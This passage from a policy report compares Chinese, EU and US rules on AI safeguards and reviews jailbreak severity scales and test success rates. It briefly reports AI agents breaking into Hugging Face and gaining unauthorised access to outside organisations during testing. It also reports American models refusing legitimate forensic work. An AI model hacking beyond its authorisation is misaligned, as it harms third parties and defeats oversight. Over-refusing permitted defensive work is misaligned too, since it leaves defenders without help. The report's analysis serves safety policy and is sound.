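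The bank of permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't simply refuse to discuss them. But its answers must also avoid the listed risks, so it has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities find acceptable. A high score therefore partly measures how well the provider has followed China's censorship rules.

No listed risk specifically concerns hacking or biological and chemical weapons. Test questions on these subjects could come under terrorism or a general category for content prohibited by law, but a provider could meet the minimum numbers with very few of them. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but that passage isn't in the 2025 standard. A pass is therefore little evidence of how a model handles the dangers that led to the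 dispute over Fable 5.

The limit on refusals has a similar gap. The permitted questions must cover subjects such as Chinese culture and geography, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. They don't have to cover computer security or laboratory research, where Anthropic's classifiers blocked legitimate work. A Chinese provider could block all security research and still refuse fewer than 5% of the questions in its own bank.

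Enforcement depends on a filing system, in which providers submit a safety assessment to the authorities. Under the 2024 document, a provider could do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign a self-assessment, which made them answerable for the results. A provider that missed a requirement had to explain why, and the overall result was then that it "partially" met the requirements. Neither document specifies a penalty for a partial result or whether the authorities would reject the filing.

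The 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside testers, so officials could run the tests themselves. The two documents don't show how often officials do so. According to a note introducing the English translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### The EU's duty to be robust enough

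The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This roughly means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

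The EU AI Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show that it complies with the Act in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The drafters wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected the chapter to apply to only about five to 15 companies.

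OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaking or further training that removes a model's refusals. The developer must also consider how it will release the model. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources, so a developer could hardly rely on refusal training to make such a model safe. It would have to use another measure, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or not publishing the weights.

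The Code also requires a company to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more it relies on that safeguard to justify releasing a model. The company must consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective later. When testing what a model can do, the company must match the skill of the attackers it is worried about, and all its testing must use state-of-the-art methods. That last requirement helps keep the Code current as new attacks appear. UK AISI introduced its automated jailbreaking technique seven months after the Code came out, and a company that ignored such tools today would probably not meet the requirement.

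The Code requires that testers have enough time, and it gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. UK AISI had attacked Fable 5 for only a few days before Anthropic published results at launch. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code, because others had tested the model for longer.

Companies must also use qualified outside testers who don't depend on them financially. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it can't find qualified testers after a proper search. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules such as those on user data and responsible disclosure. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business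 days. These rules would give outside researchers more protection than UK AISI has, although the company still chooses who gets access.

### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the company itself decides, at least at first, whether a model's risk is acceptable. It sets levels of risk, mostly according to what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each level would require. It may release the model only if it judges the risk that remains with those safeguards to be acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it.

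The company must leave a "safety margin" when it makes this judgement, which in the Code means an allowance for error, including the possibility that someone gets past the safeguards. This is different from the band of harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose.

"Sufficiently robust" therefore means robust enough to keep the risk acceptable by criteria that the company wrote. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks. OpenAI argued that other safeguards could interrupt an attack. That justification may or may not be good enough under the Code, which doesn't specify how many hours a safeguard should last or how many jailbreaks are too many.

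The company must explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, justify the release, and state what would make that justification fail. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random examples from each relevant test. The company normally submits the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

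The Code has separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

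The company must also report an incident when it has good reason to suspect such a link. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and eventually explain the cause, including any safeguard that someone bypassed.

A bypass that researchers find before anyone is hurt, like the one in Amazon's report on Fable 5, doesn't obviously trigger any of these deadlines. Anthropic would instead have had to ask whether the finding seriously undermined its reasons for considering the model safe and, if so, update its report to the AI Office within "a reasonable amount of time". Anthropic thought the finding was minor, so it would probably have decided against an update, while American officials were treating the same finding as an emergency. Under the Code, only intervention by the AI Office would have settled this disagreement.

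### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix problems and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers are much stronger than those of UK AISI or CAISI. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

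According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties. A commentary on Huxiu puts the number of companies at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission hasn't published the full list. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what companies choose to report.

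By early October it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that attacked outside organisations, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

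Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason, according to the commentary on Huxiu, is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company is still using for research or development before putting them on the market. A company might therefore have no obligations under these rules for a model that escapes during a test. The Code's signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks during development too, but the Code is voluntary, so it may not help the AI Office if a court reads the Act narrowly.

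These cases are about what AI agents did during testing, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards. They don't show what "sufficiently robust" means when a user deliberately bypasses a safeguard. The AI Office's public actions so far have been requests for information, and it hasn't published a judgement on whether any company's safeguards meet that standard.

### Pass marks, general duties and disclosure

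A pass mark makes a missing safeguard easy to detect. Grok complied with most of Reuters' undisguised prompts, so it would have failed a 95% refusal test by a wide margin, with no need to argue about what counts as robust. Its developer would also have known the target in advance. Anthropic had no such target in June, when the US government had not published a test that Fable 5 had to pass.

The Chinese version loses some of these benefits because each provider writes its own questions. Two services could both score 95%, one on an easy question bank and the other on a hard one. A regulator could fix much of this by keeping its own secret bank, including known jailbreaks, rewording the questions for each test and setting a separate pass mark for each subject. This would make the test harder to train for, but it would still cover only the attacks the regulator had thought of, so an expert who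 invented a new one could get past a model with a perfect score.

The EU's general duty covers new attacks, and it can be stricter for a model that could help build a weapon than for one that couldn't. But it leaves companies unsure which safeguards are sufficient. According to a photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung, Virkkunen has urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, but the Code doesn't define success. Careful companies may therefore do more than they need to, and a careless one can argue that its weak safeguards were sufficient. The AI Office has 36 evaluators, too few to check many of those arguments by attacking the models itself.

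The Code is more precise about protecting models from theft. It requires companies to plan for non-government attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The drafters could have described a jailbreaker in similar detail, which would have made "sufficiently robust" much easier to test. They may have had a good reason not to, since probably no current model would withstand ten experts for several months. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, often within hours. A weaker attacker, such as one skilled person working for a week, might have been a more realistic choice.

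California takes a third approach, relying mainly on disclosure. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like the EU's Code, the law doesn't specify a refusal rate or how long a safeguard must withstand attack.

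Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct without requiring the state to know how to build a good safeguard. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it promised, which may be little, and a fine of $1 million is small for a developer of this size. The main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model, according to the commentary on Huxiu, so California has part of the EU's problem with unreleased models. Assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its models cover some of that gap.

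## How the United States has tested models since June 2026

The US government has a voluntary review of new models before release, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's directive took Fable 5 offline. The United States has no pass mark like China's and no general duty of robustness like the EU's. Officials finished the rules for the review by August and chose not to publish them. Five senators then asked how the administration tells a minor jailbreak from a serious danger. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace the voluntary review with law.

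### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks). The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

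A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as press accounts often say, so the government may see a model well before it goes on general sale.

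The order covers only models' cybersecurity capabilities and doesn't mention safeguards, biology or chemistry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably get the same score on such a benchmark, because it doesn't measure the classifiers that distinguished them. Those classifiers were the subject of the June dispute.

The early timing also makes safeguards hard to test. Developers often keep changing them until launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, so officials may test safeguards that the public version won't have. The order doesn't prevent officials from testing them anyway. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, but that was part of settling the dispute with Anthropic.

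The order rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence or clearance. It does not change agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still impose export controls on a company, whether it had declined or completed the review. A company deciding in late June whether to volunteer would have known that Commerce had just imposed such controls on Anthropic.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results, and hackers could target the government's store of this information.

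The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside government can catch the agency's mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, though adding another body would take time.

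An outside assessor could catch ordinary errors, such as a threshold that makes no allowance for chance. Suppose the threshold were 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts, Mythos Preview's score in Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3. A model with the same ability would reach 56 in only about half of its test runs. GLM-5.3 scored 50, so that threshold would have exempted it, although the gap is too small to show that the two models differ in ability. A good benchmark would allow for chance, but outsiders can't check whether the classified one does.

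### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 before the new review existed. On 26 June it limited public access to the model "following discussions with the Administration", according to the five senators' letter (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). The limit lasted until 9 July, when OpenAI launched the model after the government had worked closely with the company, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

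Neither account explains what officials asked for, or whether they were worried about the model's hacking ability or its safeguards. Officials had reason to worry about the safeguards because UK AISI was finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI defended the July release by pointing to its repairs and its other safeguards.

On the public evidence, UK AISI's testers got further in bypassing GPT-5.6's safeguards than Fable 5's. Yet OpenAI faced a delayed launch, while Anthropic faced an export order backed by criminal penalties. The difference may be justified, since holding back a model is easier than recalling one, and an official said in June that other companies' models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. But because officials have not published their criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether they applied the same standard to both companies.

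Early government access to models was becoming normal. In May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports.

### The unpublished framework

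On 3 August a White House official said the framework for these reviews had been complete by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms.

According to the order's rough outline, the framework should explain how a developer finds out whether its model is covered, how officials must protect a company's secrets while they have the model, and how the government and developers choose trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as measuring offensive ability, as the order suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that the public still didn't know which models were included, where the thresholds were or who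 the trusted partners would be. It was also unclear whether any allied government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The threshold is secret because, under the order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the order doesn't classify the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but gave no reason for withholding the framework. Forlini couldn't tell whether officials had a national security concern or just didn't want comments from outside experts.

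Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right also wanted the framework published. It argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

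Administration officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. CAISI had been the main public source of American test results. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

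The pause seems not to have covered Chinese models, or not for long, because CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. But for Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI's researchers thought of the safeguards, and Anthropic had a strong interest in quoting the favourable part. A short report from CAISI could have confirmed or corrected the summary without describing any jailbreaks.

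### What the senators asked

The senators' letter is dated 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent it to six senior officials, including Bessent and Lutnick. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns in June, but complained that nobody could predict what it would do next.

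The senators' sixth request bears most directly on safeguards. They asked what the criteria were for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions, and how officials would distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, vulnerabilities a company can repair, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk. They also wanted developers with comparable models to get the same treatment.

These categories are useful, but they overlap. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding was an isolated jailbreak. It was also repairable, since Anthropic blocked the technique within 18 days. The model involved had hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release generally without safeguards. An official could therefore put the same report in any of the three categories and reach a different decision each time. Criteria would need to specify which consideration comes first, for example by treating a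 narrow jailbreak as an emergency only if it exposes the dangerous ability.

The senators' fifth request was for a way for companies to contest decisions. They asked what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take, how the company could appeal and what standard would apply in an emergency. Anthropic could have used such a process to show Commerce that weaker models reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report. That evidence might not have changed the decision, especially if officials had other findings, but they would have had to explain why it didn't.

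The senators also asked what legal basis officials have for informally pressing a developer to make changes while an export control is possible, and how officials record such requests. This would cover the new classifier for Fable 5 and perhaps the limit on GPT-5.6. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

According to the senators' letter, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the forensic work. The senators worry that developers facing a "black-box" process will overcorrect by making their models refuse even more. The Hugging Face case is a clear example of a false positive hurting a defender during an attack, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

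The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is unclear whether the administration replied. A private reply would not have given the companies or the public the standards the senators had asked for, and the framework remained undisclosed after the deadline.

### Secrecy and published criteria

Officials have given little explanation for the secrecy, but some of the arguments for it are strong. If the NSA published its benchmark tasks, developers could train on them, and a good score would then mean less. The tasks might also reveal which attacks the agency considers practical. An unfixed jailbreak is even more sensitive, because readers could copy it.

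There is also an argument for discretion, since written criteria, like fixed tests, may not fit a new attack. If officials had to wait for a hearing while criminals used a bypass to break into hospital networks, the delay could do more harm than a mistaken shutdown. A precise public threshold might also tempt a developer to release a model that scores just below it.

These arguments mostly support keeping the attacks and test questions secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, how long a company has to fix a problem, or what it must show to get a restriction lifted, because none of that helps an attacker. UK AISI already publishes findings about safeguards while keeping its methods confidential, and the senators' offer to accept a classified annex is similar.

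Withholding evidence from the developer is hardest to defend. If Amazon's report was all the government had, withholding it protected nothing, because Amazon had already given it to Anthropic. If officials knew of a worse bypass, Anthropic needed the details to block it. Officials could probably have described the weakness without revealing how they learned of it, even if they had to protect an intelligence source.

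Officials could publish criteria and still respond quickly in an emergency. A rule could let them act at once, then require them to give the company the evidence, hear its answer and review the decision by a fixed date. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but they would know how to contest a decision.

The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) argues that the secret threshold and the 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. The claim is somewhat overstated for the order alone, since a developer can legally decline the review, but it is fair when combined with Commerce's export powers, which make declining risky.

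### The accord and the three bills

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that Trump and six companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

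In early December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which is still not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, before the control standards and board reviews are due in January. The auditors could check how well models resist jailbreaks, but only if their assignment includes it.

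Advocacy groups had already argued that voluntary measures weren't enough. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the testing organisation FAR.AI asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government.

The three bills go some way towards this. Schiff, one of the five senators, is behind the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

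| Bill | Who tests | Standard | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer must get approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block a model |

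All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run the evaluations. That regulator, rather than Congress, would probably decide how well a safeguard has to withstand attack and what counts as proof. A law could therefore pass without answering the senators' question about isolated jailbreaks, though the regulator might then have a legal duty to answer it.

The bills differ more over evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, so officials would have their own results. Under the other two bills, officials would rely on reports from outside organisations. Those organisations may be able to hire skilled attackers more easily than the government can, but they will have some reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

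The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already included independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on matters such as audits and risk disclosure, according to FAI, a policy group. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined the revised one.

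Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would have changed the events of June the most. Its sponsors promise emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", together with due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Commerce would have had to argue that Amazon's bypass met that description, and Anthropic could have disputed that. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would have had to approve Fable 5 before its launch. Amazon's researchers found their technique after the launch, so the dispute would probably have been about withdrawing the approval.

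The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would less clearly cover a jailbreak, where a criminal gets the model to do what the criminal intends.

The draft's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Commerce could therefore order a model offline well over a year before most of the new testing rules applied.

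## Proposed standards for judging a bypass and a safeguard

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a single bypass from 0 to 4. A month later, five senators asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, a question the scale could help answer. Judging a whole safeguard is harder than rating a single bypass, because a safeguard's strength also depends on bypasses that nobody has found yet. Some proposed standards would forbid every bypass, while others would allow one if the developer fixed it quickly.

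### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

| Axis | Few or no points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
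| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Anthropic separates hacking skill from skill with language models. Hacking skill counts under capability gain, where a jailbreak scores lower if only a security expert could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Skill with language models counts under ease of weaponization. A bypass can therefore be hard to use and still be very valuable to an attacker who manages it.

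The total points determine the level, which is informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding points makes sense on such a scale if each point multiplies the danger by some factor, because multiplying quantities is the same as adding their logarithms. But if the danger is roughly gain × breadth × ease × availability, a jailbreak with no gain is harmless however widely known it is, and simple addition could still give it points on the other three axes. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0.

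*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a simple database attack that appears in common tutorials as CJS-0.

The total sets a minimum level, which a scorer can raise if they think it understates the danger. Anthropic suggests raising the level if a single output is severe enough by itself, if the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, or if it becomes worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

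The levels don't yet have a full set of required responses. For jailbreaks at the most severe level, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

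Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the date affects a jailbreak's level. A jailbreak that found the flaw just before it became public would have scored high for capability gain. If it found only this flaw, it would have scored nothing for breadth, but a scorer could still have raised its level, because Anthropic allows this for a new critical flaw in widely used software. Today the same output provides no capability gain, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

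Unlike a CJS level, a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when scanners learn to detect it. Oracle lists Log4Shell with a base score of 10.0, the maximum. A CJS level is meaningful only with a date, and it can fall while the danger is still great. Soon after Log4Shell became public, a jailbreak that only found the flaw would have added nothing, even though many companies still had to repair their systems.

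Amazon's finding about Fable 5 also scores CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. But that score covers only what the technique produced in Amazon's report. On harder code, asking Fable 5 for repairs might have exposed flaws that no weaker model could find, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

A scorer who suspected this could give the technique one point for capability gain, and the other axes would then count too. The technique had worked on several flaws, so it would earn something for breadth. It needed no special wording, although the researchers did some manual work to get their test scripts. Two of Anthropic's criteria for discoverability conflict here. The technique might score zero because a trusted reporter had kept it confidential, or full marks because programmers ask models to repair code every day. A one-point disagreement over capability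 gain could therefore move the finding from informational to some way up the scale.

In the June dispute, the CJS scale would have led both sides to ask what Fable 5 could do with this technique that other models could not, which testers can investigate. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself.

The July draft may already have a successor. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating in November. The rating covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which resemble three of the CJS axes. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so the two efforts are probably related.

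### What CNAS and 0DIN would count

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the output is) and diffusion (how far the technique can spread). CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt.

CJS has no separate axis for depth. CNAS's scheme would directly record UK AISI's progress with Fable 5, from single questions to parts of long tasks. In CJS, that progress would count only if the scorer thought it changed the capability gain or one of the other scores.

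CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and then choose a response, without assigning points. Responses would range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access. The government could also help protect the systems that the jailbreak puts at risk, which Commerce's order did not do.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for reporting AI flaws, does have a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

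Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30Q)

V, M and S are the shares of tested vendors, models and test subjects on which the technique works, and Q is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95.

Suppose another technique completely unlocks one model, with perfect answers on every subject, but fails on the other 30 models and four vendors in the test. It scores only 6.55, even if that model is by far the most dangerous. 0DIN's formula is reasonable for deciding what to pay a researcher, since a technique that works everywhere gives many companies something to fix. But it would be a poor guide to whether a government should take a model offline, because it doesn't compare the answers with what attackers can already get.

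### Objections to the scores

Developers currently grade the severity of jailbreaks reported to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager who has reported jailbreaks himself. Resilient Cyber has a similar worry about CJS and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws.

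The rule against lowering a level doesn't solve this, because a developer that wants a low level can give low scores on the axes to begin with. A published rubric helps more, since outsiders with the evidence can repeat the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened.

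The moving baseline is a deeper problem. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, helps attackers 10% more than the best help available before it. A scorer might reasonably call each gain small, but after ten releases attackers would have 2.6 times the help they started with.

The industry has recognised the difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice. A good reason to let the baseline move is that blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders.

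One solution would be to publish two scores. Officials could use a score against today's tools to judge whether withdrawing this model would achieve anything. A score against the tools available on a fixed date would show how much the overall danger had grown, even if no single developer was responsible. Scorers would also have to decide whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if it gives the same help only after a jailbreak. If it counts, one technique that breaks every model could score zero on each of them.

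Resilient Cyber objects that CJS doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a different problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's production systems. CVSS scores for software flaws have had the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped using them to set federal repair deadlines and adopted a method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A government could misuse a jailbreak score in the same way by making it an automatic trigger for a shutdown.

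### Standards for a whole safeguard

The simplest standard is no bypass at all, which officials reportedly demanded of Anthropic in June. It is most defensible where one bypass could be catastrophic. If a complete set of instructions for a pathogen could kill thousands of people, perhaps nobody should sell access to a model that might reveal it. But that is an argument for removing the model's dangerous ability or withholding the model, because no safeguard can meet the standard. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none matched its ordinary safety rating under jailbreak attack. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* puts the programme's own count at 11. If every model fails the standard,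 officials have to choose whom to punish, and developers have a reason not to look for bypasses.

A maximum success rate is easier to apply. Anyone with the same prompts can repeat the test, and a safeguard as weak as Grok's was in January would fail immediately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 50 tries for an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards and 12 for Neon's. A patient person could make 50 attempts in an afternoon.

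A success rate should also be reported with a second measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both the harmful requests a model refuses and the harmless ones it answers. MLCommons reports the "Resilience Gap", which is how much a model's performance drops under attack. The gap helps identify safeguards that work only when no one is trying to bypass them, but it is zero for a model that already answers everything without an attack.

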